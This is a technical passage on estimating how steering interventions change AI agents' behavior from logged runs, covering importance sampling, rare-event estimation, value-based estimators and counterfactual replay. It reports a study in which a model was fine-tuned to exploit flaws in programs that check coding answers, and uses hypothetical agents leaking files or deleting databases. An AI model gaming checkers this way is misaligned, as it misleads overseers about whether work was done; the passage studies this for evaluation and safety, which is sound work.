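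Suppose the original model calls a user a "numskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The altered model says "numskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. As λ rises, nearly all the insults an evaluator sees are "numskull", so the line gives an estimated insult rate of one in a million, although the true rate is 11 in a million.

Importance sampling has the same weakness. A sample from the altered model will almost certainly not contain "buffoon", so the estimate will again be about one in a million. The estimate is unbiased only because a very rare sample does contain the word and gives an enormous overestimate. Mixing in some of the original model limits the weights but doesn't help sample the word, because the original model hardly ever produces it either.

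One proposed remedy is to limit how many times more probable the altered model can make any token, so that it doesn't crowd out the failures the original model is most likely to produce. The researchers who developed logit path extrapolation replied that such a limit is mainly a way to choose a better model for importance sampling. Nobody appears to have tested whether the straight line still holds with the limit in place.

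EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran into this problem while studying reward hacking. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b to exploit flaws in the programs that check coding answers, and tried to estimate the exploit rate at successive checkpoints. A second fine-tuned copy wrote the opening words of the reasoning, and the model under study continued from there. This is a form of switching in which the weights depend only on the opening words.

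| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

At checkpoint 1, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate is based on very few exploits, but sampling noise cannot explain so large a gap. At checkpoint 76, the estimate was 140%, although a rate cannot exceed 100%.

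The cause was that the two models reached exploits differently. The second copy usually reasoned about cheating from the start. But in 62.5% of the 56 exploits that EleutherAI examined from checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained no words about cheating. It was ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code that exploited the checker. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits were like this, and the estimates were much closer.

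The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the types of exploit that would later exceed a rate of 10% from those that would not. EleutherAI points out that this was an easy test, because only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits and the other eight came from models trained on unrelated data.

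### Events as rare as one in a billion

A better sampling model has to make the event common without favoring some routes to it over others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a small change to the model's weights for this purpose. The training objective raises the probability of the event and penalizes the KL divergence from the original model at each token. The penalty gets stronger when the effective sample size falls too low.

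They chose mostly harmless events whose probabilities they could verify, such as the appearance of a particular word. For a reference value, they ran the original model normally and added up the probability of the word at each position until the word appeared. Every run contributes to this sum, even if the word never appears. With about a million runs, the reference value for an event with a probability of four in a billion had a standard error of 0.74%. Estimating a probability of one in a billion by counting appearances would take about 100 billion runs to reach a standard error of 10%.

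The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated estimates, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. With training included, the method was 949 times more efficient than plain sampling.

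Yang and colleagues also trained a single steering vector with the same objective. It lost more of its advantage as they required greater accuracy, which suggests that one vector cannot adjust for all the ways an event can occur at once. Events that combine several words were harder even for the full method. When three words had to appear in any order, the method needed at best 196 times fewer samples and 11 times less total compute than plain sampling. For the most common combination, which had a probability of 0.66%, the method used about 146 times as much compute as plain sampling because of training.

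*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method for rare outputs, which Yang and colleagues describe as repeatedly rewriting the end of a text and favoring versions with a higher score. In their comparison on five words, it gave good estimates for the two most common but never produced the other three, which had probabilities below about two in a million. Yang and colleagues did not test the method of Angell and colleagues, because building and tuning its steered model requires examples of the behavior, which are hard to obtain for very rare events.

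### Applying the results to an agent's logs

These experiments show that exact probabilities from two versions of a model can give accurate estimates, at least for fairly short texts. But if one steered model gives poor weights, Angell and colleagues can choose another and sample again, which is impossible for an evaluator who has only the original agent's log.

The original agent's log is more useful when an intervention is meant to make violations rarer, because the original agent commits them more often and its log resembles the steered samples in these experiments. If the two agents in the invoice example swapped places, the intervention would reduce the leak rate from 6% to 0.2%, and a log of 1,000 original runs would measure the remaining leak rate as precisely as 32,000 fresh runs. This works only if the intervened agent leaks in ways that are already common in the log. If steering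 creates a new way to leak, the estimate will probably be too low, as EleutherAI's estimates were.

Length is a greater obstacle for agents, although Yang and colleagues point out that a longer input adds no factors to the weight. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens of web pages and writes 500, the weight is a product of 500 ratios. A coding agent that writes 20,000 tokens produces far more text than any of these tests covered.

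None of the experiments included an environment that responded to the model's actions. For conversations with a simulated user, Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the ratios over all the model's turns, but they did not test it. The same formula applies to an agent with tools, because the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratios. But an evaluator has to run the less safe agent to sample from it, preferably in an isolated copy of the environment, and the estimate then describes behavior in that copy.

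Steering also cannot make rare situations in the environment more common. Suppose a violation requires a choice that the agent makes once in 1,000 runs and a misconfigured server that it encounters once in 100. The violation rate is one in 100,000. If steering raises the probability of the choice to one half, a violation still occurs only once in 200 runs. If the agent already makes the choice every time, steering toward it does not make violations more frequent.

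The way Yang and colleagues compute their references may be the most useful part for someone who has only logs. It can be adapted to an agent by replacing the word with a dangerous action, such as deleting a database, and using the intervened agent's probabilities:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ρ₁:ₜ₋₁ π′(delete | hₜ)

For each logged run, the inner sum covers the steps up to the first deletion, and ρ₁:ₜ₋₁ is the product of the ratios before step t. In the earlier example, the intervened agent deletes a database in 5% of runs but the log contains no deletions, so ordinary reweighting gives an estimate of zero. This formula gives 5%, because a forward pass gives the probability of deletion at each step even though the original agent never took that action. The evaluator must compute the probability of the whole action, which is easiest when the agent chooses from a fixed menu. The estimate covers only whether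 the agent deletes the database, not what happens afterwards.

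## Value estimates and first-order approximations

A forward pass shows how likely the intervened agent is to delete a database, but the effect on the whole run also depends on what follows the deletion. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected outcome from a particular point in a run. Value functions relate one-step effects exactly to the closed-loop effect, but the calculation requires quantities that the log lacks. An evaluator can approximate those quantities by substituting the logged situations or by fitting a model of the values.

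### Value, action-value and advantage

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give the standard definitions. For an outcome Y that the evaluator reads off at the end of a run, they become:

- The value V(h) is the average outcome when the original agent continues from history h.
- The action-value Q(h, a) is the average outcome when the agent takes action a at h and the original agent continues from there.
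- The advantage A(h, a) is Q(h, a) − V(h), the amount by which action a raises or lowers the expected outcome.

In the invoice example, let Y be 1 if the run ends in a leak. A positive advantage is then bad:

| Situation | Value | Action | Action-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.002 | Open the whole folder | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| Start | 0.002 | Open only the invoice | 0 | −0.002 |
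| Folder open | 0.10 | Attach the contract | 1 | 0.90 |
| Folder open | 0.10 | Leave it out | 0 | −0.10 |

Opening the folder breaks no rule, but it has a positive advantage because the original agent leaks the contract in a tenth of the runs where it opens the folder.

### The performance difference identity

The closed-loop effect equals the sum of the original agent's advantages over the runs of the intervened agent:

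Δ = E′[Σₜ A(hₜ, aₜ)]

Schulman and colleagues credit this identity to Kakade and Langford (2002). Q(hₜ, aₜ) is the average of V(hₜ₊₁) over the environment's possible responses, so the average advantage at step t is the average of V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ). When we add these differences over a run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the starting value. The final outcome averages to the intervened agent's expected outcome, and the starting value averages to the original agent's. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) shows the same cancellation for discounted rewards.

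In the invoice example, the first step contributes

0.40 × 0.098 − 0.60 × 0.002 = 0.038

The intervened agent has the folder open in 40% of its runs. Its average advantage in that state is 0.15 × 0.90 − 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the second step contributes 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020. The closed-loop effect is the total, 0.058.

### Using the logged situations instead

The identity requires situations in the proportions that the intervened agent reaches them, which the log doesn't provide. The first-order estimate uses the logged situations instead. The original agent has the folder open in only 2% of its runs, so the second step now contributes 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and the total is 0.039.

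This estimate is two thirds of the true effect. It is much closer than the 0.001 from looking at the email step alone, because the advantage of opening the folder already includes the leaks that the original agent would later cause. The missing 0.019 comes from the two changes acting together, since the intervened agent opens the folder more often and is also more likely to attach the contract once it has.

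Schulman and colleagues note that the estimate matches the true effect to first order, so its error shrinks faster than the effect as the intervention gets weaker. In the invoice example, halving both probability changes reduces the error to a quarter, from 0.019 to about 0.005.

An evaluator with exact action probabilities doesn't even need a model of the values. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for language models that uses only the logged outcomes and the ratio ρₜ between each action's probabilities under the two agents:

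Δ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)

A logged leak has ratios of 20 and 1.5, so the inner sum is 19 + 0.5 = 19.5. Leaks make up 0.002 of the log, and 0.002 × 19.5 = 0.039, as before. Full reweighting would multiply the ratios instead, which gives 0.002 × (30 − 1) = 0.058.

Adding the ratios instead of multiplying them greatly reduces the noise. For runs of 20,000 tokens with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token, under the same log-normal assumption as for the effective sample size, the sum has a standard deviation of about 6, compared with nearly 500 million for the product. With 10,000 logged runs, the standard error of the first-order estimate would be at most about 0.06. But the estimate leaves out every interaction between steps, so at this length it can still be inaccurate despite its small standard error. Using one ratio per action instead of one per token keeps the interactions within each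 action but still omits those between actions.

### How large the error can be

Suppose the total variation distance between the two agents is at most ε at every history, and no advantage is larger than Aₘₐₓ in size. A limit on the error follows in four steps:

1. The original agent's advantages average to zero under its own probabilities. The intervened agent's average advantage at a history is therefore Σₐ [π′(a | h) − π(a | h)] A(h, a), which is at most 2εAₘₐₓ in size.
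2. As in the earlier side-by-side comparison, the chance that the two agents have chosen differently before step t is at most (t − 1)ε. The two distributions of histories at step t therefore differ by at most that much in total variation.
3. Replacing one distribution with the other changes the average in the first step by at most twice its largest size times this distance, or 4(t − 1)ε²Aₘₐₓ.
4. Over T steps, these terms add up to 2T(T − 1)ε²Aₘₐₓ, or about 2T²ε²Aₘₐₓ.

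The table below gives the limits for 50 steps and advantages of at most 1. For comparison, the middle column gives the earlier limit on the whole effect, which is Tε for an outcome between 0 and 1.

| Largest change per step (ε) | Limit on the whole effect | Limit on the first-order estimate's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.96 |

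The first-order estimate is useful at ε = 0.001, where the effect could be as large as five percentage points and the estimate is accurate to within half a point. The bound is almost useless at ε = 0.01.

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the invoice example, the largest change per step is 0.38 and the largest advantage is 0.90, so the bound is 0.52, about 27 times the actual error of 0.019. These bounds were first developed for training, and even there Schulman and colleagues found that following the theory would make each update very small, so they limited the average KL divergence instead.

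The bound is too loose to be useful for long texts. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that it is 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper also derives tighter bounds that grow with T^1.5 or T instead of T², where T is the number of tokens. The best of these gives 4.1 in the same example, which is still too large to be informative.

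An evaluator also can't measure ε from a log, because ε is the largest change at any history, including histories missing from the log. Li and colleagues prove that a small average divergence doesn't limit the maximum, since the two agents could differ greatly in a situation the original agent almost never reaches. Qi and colleagues derive a bound that needs only averages over the original agent's histories. For an outcome between 0 and 1, however, their bound on the error is four times the sum of the average total variation distances, and the whole effect is at most that sum.

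### The gradient with respect to an activation

The first-order estimate becomes even cheaper when the evaluator wants to compare many steering vectors. Let ∇ₓ log π(a | h) be the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the activation x. If we add a vector v at dose α, the probability of action a starts to change at the rate

π(a | h) ∇ₓ log π(a | h) · v

Putting this into the first-order estimate gives

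Δ ≈ α G · v, where G = E[Σₜ A(hₜ, aₜ) ∇ₓ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

The average is over the original agent's runs. The evaluator can replace each advantage with the run's outcome minus the average outcome. This adds noise but leaves G unchanged on average. In a language model, the evaluator also has to sum the gradient over all the tokens that receive the vector.

Each logged run needs one forward and one backward pass. After that, predicting the effect of adding any vector at the same layer takes a single dot product. To estimate the effect of ablating a sparse autoencoder feature, the evaluator takes the dot product of the gradient at each token with that token's shift, −zd, and sums the results. Here z is the feature's activation at that token and d is its decoder direction. This method is attribution patching with the run's outcome as the score instead of the probability of the next token.

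G · v is the slope of the dose-response curve at a dose of zero, and it can predict the effects of larger doses poorly. The S-shaped curve α⁴/(α⁴ + m⁴) used earlier to illustrate Pinto's results is flat at zero, so the gradient would predict no effect at any dose. The effect of Yap's tool-use vector reversed between doses of 2 and 3, so even a correct slope would have had the wrong sign for the higher dose.

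### Policy Gradient Steering

Poupart and colleagues use this gradient to build a steering vector. Their method, Policy Gradient Steering, scores a small batch of runs for the desired behavior, computes G, and adds it to the activations.

They tested it in a gridworld where a small network walks from a start square to a goal by an upper or a lower route. The network had learned only to reach the goal. They then fitted each method to runs of the unsteered network and tried to steer it towards each route in turn:

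| Method | Takes the upper route when steered up | Takes the lower route when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST (patterns from successes and failures) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer (gradient of a classifier) | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

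The three contrastive methods compare activations from upper-route and lower-route runs. At the square where the routes split, the network receives the same observation in both, so its activations are identical. Any difference in the averages comes from squares further along. The resulting vector therefore describes where the network ends up after the split, and adding it at the split does little to change the choice. The gradient avoids this problem because raising the probability of "up" requires a different change in the activations than raising the probability of "down", even when the starting activations are the same. One demonstration of each route was enough to reach the same 0.82 and 0.83.

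This argument holds only if the network sees just its current observation. A language model's activations also reflect its earlier text, so they may differ between two runs before the decision. But if researchers label whole transcripts as successes or failures and average over all the tokens, the vector may still mostly reflect what happened after the decision.

To set the dose, Poupart and colleagues use the Fisher matrix, which records how strongly the action probabilities respond to small changes in the activations:

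F = E[∇ₓ log π(a | h) ∇ₓ log π(a | h)ᵀ]

For a small dose, the KL divergence is about ½α² vᵀFv. A KL budget of B therefore gives

α = √(2B / vᵀFv)

If vᵀFv is 0.05 and the budget is 0.1 nats, the dose is 2. The formula becomes unstable when vᵀFv is close to zero, because a very small estimated response produces a very large dose. This happened with one direction fitted by low-rank fine-tuning, a baseline in the gridworld. That method's KL divergence averaged 0.138 instead of the budgeted 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.097.

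When several vectors are applied together, their combined KL divergence can exceed the sum of their separate budgets. In a chess network, Poupart and colleagues fitted three vectors for three tactics and gave each a budget of 0.1 nats. Together the vectors produced a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. By the quadratic formula, three vectors with unrelated effects would give 0.3 nats and three identical ones 0.9, so the effects of these vectors must have overlapped considerably.

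Equal KL divergences can also lead to very different closed-loop effects. In simulated football, several interventions each changed one team's policy by about 0.1 nats per decision to increase completed passes. The unmodified team completed 6.0 passes per match. Policy Gradient Steering raised this to 29.8 and low-rank fine-tuning to 32.0, while a random vector gave 5.6 and ordinary fine-tuning 4.8. The results varied widely between matches, but KL divergence alone clearly could not have predicted the differences between interventions.

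These vectors came from runs of the same policy that the researchers later steered. When the runs come from another policy, Poupart and colleagues use per-decision ratios, which still ignore the change in which situations arise. They tested this by using another team's play to fit a vector for one football team. Completed passes rose from 9.0 per match to 37.2 without the ratios and 48.2 with them, with standard deviations between matches of 13 and 17. The vector worked in both cases, but useful steering requires only a roughly correct direction, while predicting the number of passes would also require the correct size.

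### Fitted Q evaluation

The first-order estimate uses the original agent's values. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the intervened agent's values directly, by working backwards through the log:

1. For the last step of each run, fit a model Q̂ that predicts the outcome from the history and the action.
2. Go back one step. For each run, look at the history that came next and average Q̂ over the actions that the intervened agent might take there.
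3. Use these averages as targets to fit Q̂ for the earlier step, and repeat until the first step.
4. Average the first step's predictions over the intervened agent's possible first actions.

In the invoice example, we can treat all runs with an open folder as the same situation. At the last step, a leak occurs if and only if the agent attaches the contract. The intervened agent attaches it with probability 0.15, so opening the folder has a value of 0.15. The agent opens the folder with probability 0.40, so the estimate is 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06, which is correct.

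Fitted Q evaluation gives exactly this answer on any log with at least one leak, whereas reweighting 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.042. It is more precise because it can join the start of one run to the end of another, and because it takes the probabilities 0.40 and 0.15 from forward passes instead of estimating them from a few leaks. In the 14% of logs without a leak, the model's prediction of what attaching the contract leads to is a guess.

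When an agent writes free text, the evaluator can't average over every possible action. It can instead sample a few actions from the intervened agent at each logged history and score them with Q̂. This requires no environment, but Q̂ must then predict the results of untried actions.

Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that if the chosen type of model can't represent the true values, the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data. For this reason, they consider estimates based on regression alone untrustworthy.

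Errors can also grow from step to step. *Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) distinguishes two assumptions about the set of functions that the model can represent. Realizability means that the set contains the intervened agent's true values. Bellman completeness is a stronger assumption, which requires that working back one step from any function in the set always gives a function in the set. Without completeness, the estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the log covers every feature the model uses. For example, if each backward step multiplies an error by 1.1, an initial error of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps.

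### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines fitted values with importance weights. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. For an outcome at the end of the run, their estimator starts from Dₜ₊₁ = Y at the last step and works backwards:

Dₜ = V̂(hₜ) + ρₜ [Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(hₜ, aₜ)]

Here V̂(hₜ) is the average of Q̂ over the intervened agent's actions. At each step, the estimator starts with the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the prediction's error. The final estimate is the average of D₁ over the log.

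Suppose a fitted model gives opening the folder a value of 0.12 instead of 0.15 and is otherwise correct. Its own estimate would be 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.048. In the 98% of runs without an open folder, the correction is zero and D₁ is 0.048. In the other 2%, it is 20 × (0.15 − 0.12) = 0.60, so D₁ is 0.648. The average is

0.98 × 0.048 + 0.02 × 0.648 = 0.060

The bias has disappeared. With 1,000 runs the standard error is 0.0027, about a sixteenth of the standard error from reweighting alone.

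The name "doubly robust" refers to settings where researchers must estimate both the values and the action probabilities. If either model is correct, the estimate converges to the right answer as the data grow. For a steered language model, forward passes already supply the probabilities, so the estimator is unbiased however poor Q̂ is, provided there is overlap. In practice, Q̂ helps by reducing variance. The evaluator has to fit Q̂ on separate data, for instance by splitting the log in two.

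The variance can still be very large. Each correction is multiplied by all the earlier ratios, so errors in Q̂ late in a run are scaled by the same long product as in ordinary reweighting. Even exact value estimates don't remove the noise from an unpredictable environment.

Jiang and Li note that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic for practical use, so researchers assume that the average is normally distributed. That assumption is least reliable when a few heavily weighted runs dominate the average, which often happens when violations are rare.

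### An error bound computed from the log

Li and Jiang's method, Q-MMR, comes with an error bound that an evaluator can calculate. It works forwards and gives every logged run a weight at every step. All weights start at one. At step t, the method chooses new weights so that, for every function f in a chosen set,

average of wₜ f(hₜ, aₜ) = average of wₜ₋₁ Σₐ π′(a | hₜ) f(hₜ, a)

The left side uses the logged actions, and the right side uses the actions the intervened agent would take at the same histories. If exact equality is impossible, the method minimizes the largest difference between the two sides, called the matching loss. If several sets of weights do equally well, it chooses the set with the smallest average squared weight.

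The weights only have to correct differences that affect the functions' values. In the earlier example, the agent searched for either "Oslo weather" or "weather Oslo", with the same total probability before and after the intervention. If every function in the set treats the two searches alike, all the weights stay at one, and weighting doesn't make the log any less useful.

The bound adds up the matching loss and a sampling-noise term from each step. It requires realizability but not completeness, and a more complex set of functions loosens it only by increasing the losses or weights. With linear functions, Q-MMR gives the same estimate as fitted Q evaluation, so its weights can also grow exponentially. The bound grows with them, so the evaluator can see from it that the estimate may be unreliable.

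The guarantee is too loose for most safety questions. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the noise term at each step is

(root-mean-square weight) × √(2 ln(2(T + 1)/δ) / N)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. Consider the easiest case, in which the intervention changes nothing and all the weights are one. With 50 steps, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the terms add up to 6.3. Reducing the total to 0.05 would take about 16 million logged runs. A standard guarantee of the same precision (Hoeffding's inequality) needs only 738 fresh rollouts. The Q-MMR estimate itself may be much more accurate than its bound, but the evaluator can't rely on that.

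A small bound can also be wrong if realizability fails. In the invoice example, suppose the functions depend on whether the agent attached the contract but not on whether it opened the folder. Q-MMR could then match the averages perfectly with weights close to one, and the estimated leak rate would be 0.003 instead of 0.06. Neither the matching loss nor the weights would reveal the error.

### When histories never repeat

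The invoice example is easy because thousands of runs pass through the same few situations, but an agent's long transcripts almost never repeat. A value model therefore has at most one logged example of each history, and it must generalize from different histories to predict anything about other actions. Grouping similar transcripts can add bias, as it does in reweighting.

Doubly robust estimation doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on the importance weights wherever the value model is poor. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) proves a broader limit on methods that query the new policy only at logged histories, as fitted Q evaluation and reweighting do. No such method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every history-dependent policy from a manageable amount of data, even under strong assumptions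 about how well the log covers the environment's hidden states. Methods that fit a model of the environment can avoid this limit in some settings, because they also query the policy at histories generated by that model. An evaluator who has the steered model can query it at any history, but needs a good enough model of the environment to generate the right ones.

Zhang and Jiang left one case open for such methods, in which the logging policy also depends on its history and only a longer stretch of later observations reveals the hidden state. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proved that an environment model doesn't always help in this case. In the paper's example, an agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical. If its first move is straight ahead, an unknown property of the environment determines its lane.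 Gates along the way can reset the lane, which erases the effect of that first move. The logging policy often uses gates and the new policy never does, so only logged runs without gates provide information about the new policy's outcome.

The logging policy gives every action a probability of at least one sixth and visits both lanes often, so the log would pass the usual coverage checks. But the number of logged runs needed to identify the right environment with 90% reliability rises from 43 for runs of 4 steps to 143,982 for runs of 24 steps, even when the evaluator knows that only two environments are possible. Jajoo describes this as a worst case, not a typical navigation task. Seven fresh runs of the new policy are enough at any length. If the log records the agent's lane after the first move, four logged runs are enough, so saving the hidden state of an agent's environment can help far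 more than collecting additional transcripts.

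## Replaying recorded runs from the point of intervention

If a log includes saved environment states, an evaluator can put the intervened agent back into a recorded run and observe what it does. A developer can also use replay to investigate whether the intervention would have prevented a particular failure, such as the leak of a contract. The closed-loop effect doesn't measure this because it is an average over many runs.

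### What one run would have been

Running the steered agent again on the same task doesn't answer the developer's question, because the new run has new random draws and may end differently by chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates two questions that researchers often confuse. The intervention question is what an altered model does in general, and the counterfactual question is what a particular text would have been if the altered model had written it with the same random draws.

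To keep the sampling randomness fixed, the evaluator has to separate it from the model's scores. The Gumbel-max construction does this by adding a noise value uᵢ = −ln(−ln r) to the logit ℓᵢ of each possible token i, where r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each token. It then chooses the token with the largest total ℓᵢ + uᵢ, which gives every token the same probability as ordinary sampling. Adding the same noise values to the steered logits and again choosing the largest total gives the counterfactual token.

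The log doesn't contain the noise, but the logged token restricts what it could have been, because that token must have had the largest total. Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise that fits the log in three steps:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).
2. Draw each other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit, keeping only values below the winning total.
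3. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its noise.

Take the earlier example of an agent that can search, ask or send an email, and suppose each choice is a single token. The log shows a search. With log-probabilities as logits, one draw might give:

| Token | Original logit | Noise | Original total | Steered logit | Steered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.36 | 0.86 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.17 |
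| Ask | −1.61 | 1.20 | −0.41 | −1.90 | −0.70 |
| Send | −2.30 | 1.70 | −0.60 | −1.05 | 0.65 |

With this noise, the steered agent would have sent the email. Other noise values are also consistent with the logged search, so the evaluator repeats the draw many times. Across these draws, the steered agent would still have searched in 71% of cases, sent the email in 28% and asked the user in 0.5%. In a fresh run, the steered agent searches 50% of the time, sends the email 35% of the time and asks the user 15% of the time.

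These answers depend on the noise model. A program could instead lay the three probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and use one random number to pick a point. Each agent would behave exactly as before, but the counterfactuals would change:

| After a logged search, the steered agent would have | Gumbel noise | One random number |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 71% | 71% |
| Asked the user | 0.5% | 21% |
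| Sent the email | 28% | 7% |

No amount of data on how the two agents behave can show which column is right. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and justify Gumbel noise mainly by its long use in research on decision-making. An evaluator who has the random seed and knows how the software turns random numbers into tokens can use the actual sampling method instead.

The choice of noise model doesn't affect Δ, because all valid ones give the same averages. It does affect claims about how many runs an intervention broke. If the original agent succeeds in 70% of runs and the intervened agent in 75%, the share of runs that went from success to failure could be anything from 0 to 25%.

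### Side effects on unrelated text

Ravfogel and colleagues used these counterfactuals to look for side effects. They had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, then generated the counterfactual text under several interventions. Two interventions were steering methods, one for honesty and one for gender. The others changed the weights, through instruction tuning or edits to a single fact, such as changing the Louvre's location to Rome.

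An intervention without side effects would have left nearly all these sentences unchanged. The fact edits came closest, but still changed 10% to 15% of the text, measured by edit distance. In one example, instruction tuning changed an Egyptian weightlifter in the text to a squash player. The researchers conclude that steering also has considerable effects on unrelated text.

The fact edits also often failed to change the fact they targeted. For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome. One counterfactual that moved it also changed the museum's founding date from 1308 to 1108 and credited the museum to a pope.

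Edit distance exaggerates an intervention's direct effect because one changed token alters the context for everything after it. The replay then applies the noise that selected each original word to a different sentence, where that noise has little connection to the original choice.

Sharing random numbers between two runs is useful only while their outcomes remain correlated. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, give the variance of the difference between two outcomes:

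Var(Y′ − Y) = Var(Y′) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(Y′, Y)

If both agents succeed half the time, the variance of the difference between paired outcomes is 0.5 for independent runs and 0.1 for runs with a correlation of 0.8. Correlated runs therefore need one fifth as many pairs to reach the same precision. This advantage disappears once the runs have diverged and their outcomes are no longer correlated.

The evaluator can still use shared noise to find which runs need replaying. For each logged run, the evaluator draws noise consistent with the logged tokens and applies it to the steered logits along the recorded text. If no token changes, the counterfactual run is identical to the logged one, so its outcome is already known. Otherwise, the evaluator restores the environment at the first changed token and runs the steered agent from there.

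Suppose runs last 30 steps and the agent's text has a 2% chance of changing at each step. About 55% of runs never diverge, and the rest diverge partway through, so each run needs an average of 7.7 new environment steps instead of 30. If the chance is 20% per step, the average rises to 26. Agents that write long reasoning are closer to the 20% case. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing and the agent writes 200 tokens per step, its text changes in 18% of steps, even if most of the changes don't affect what it does.

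### Branching replay and the placebo

The noise construction covers only the model's text. To learn how the environment would respond after a divergence, the evaluator has to run it:

1. Restore the environment to its state just before a chosen step.
2. Switch the intervention on and let the agent run to the end several times.
3. Restore the same state and let the original agent continue equally often. This is the placebo branch, which goes through the same procedure but changes nothing.
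4. Subtract the placebo branch's average outcome from the intervened branch's.

The placebo is necessary because rerunning an agent can change the outcome even without an intervention. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 62 failed runs by small language-model agents in a simulated back office of an online retailer. The agents issued refunds, handled recalls and corrected stock levels. Thirteen other models read the failed runs, and for each run, each model named one step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued the run five times from the replacement action and, as a placebo, five times from its own original action.

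The best model's corrections led to success in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo (95% interval 40 to 63). When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of continuations still succeeded, so without a placebo an evaluator would have credited an intervention that changed nothing with almost 28 percentage points.

The placebo also has to start from the same step as the intervention, because the success rate depends on the starting step. Canale and Soulis selected runs that rarely recovered when restarted at the first irreversible action. The average success rate from that action was 3.5%, well below the rate from random steps. In one run, the placebo succeeded in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43.

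Five continuations per branch are too few to judge a single run. If each branch succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the difference between two branches is 32 percentage points. The averages over 62 runs are more precise, but no difference between any two of the 13 models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In a second test on the same recorded runs, models watched each run as it happened and could replace one action just before it took irreversible effect, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's benefit on the failed runs fell from 45.2 points with hindsight to 30.6 without it, although three other models showed no clear change. To predict the effect of steering triggered by a live monitor, an evaluator should therefore let that monitor choose the replay points.

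Branching late in a run can save many steps. If ten steps of a 30-step run remain, five continuations on each of the two branches take 100 steps, compared with 300 for ten complete runs. However, Canale and Soulis restore a state by executing all the earlier actions again, which saves model calls but no environment steps. Saving environment steps too requires a stored snapshot of the state.

Late branching also measures a different effect, that of switching the intervention on in a situation the original agent reached. In the invoice example, branching at the email step would give 0.001 instead of 0.058, because it leaves out how the intervention changes which situations the agent reaches. Replay can include that change only if it begins no later than the first choice the intervention alters.

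### Dividing an effect among steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that can make five kinds of change at a recorded step: resample the agent's action, force a particular action, replace an observation, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. Switching models is closest to an internal intervention, since the new model could be a steered version of the original. Resampling the action from the same model shows how much the outcome depends on chance at that step.

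Redrawing one action also leads to new draws at every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah's rule for a failed run is to blame the latest step at which redrawing the action still has an effect clearly different from zero, after which the outcome is settled.

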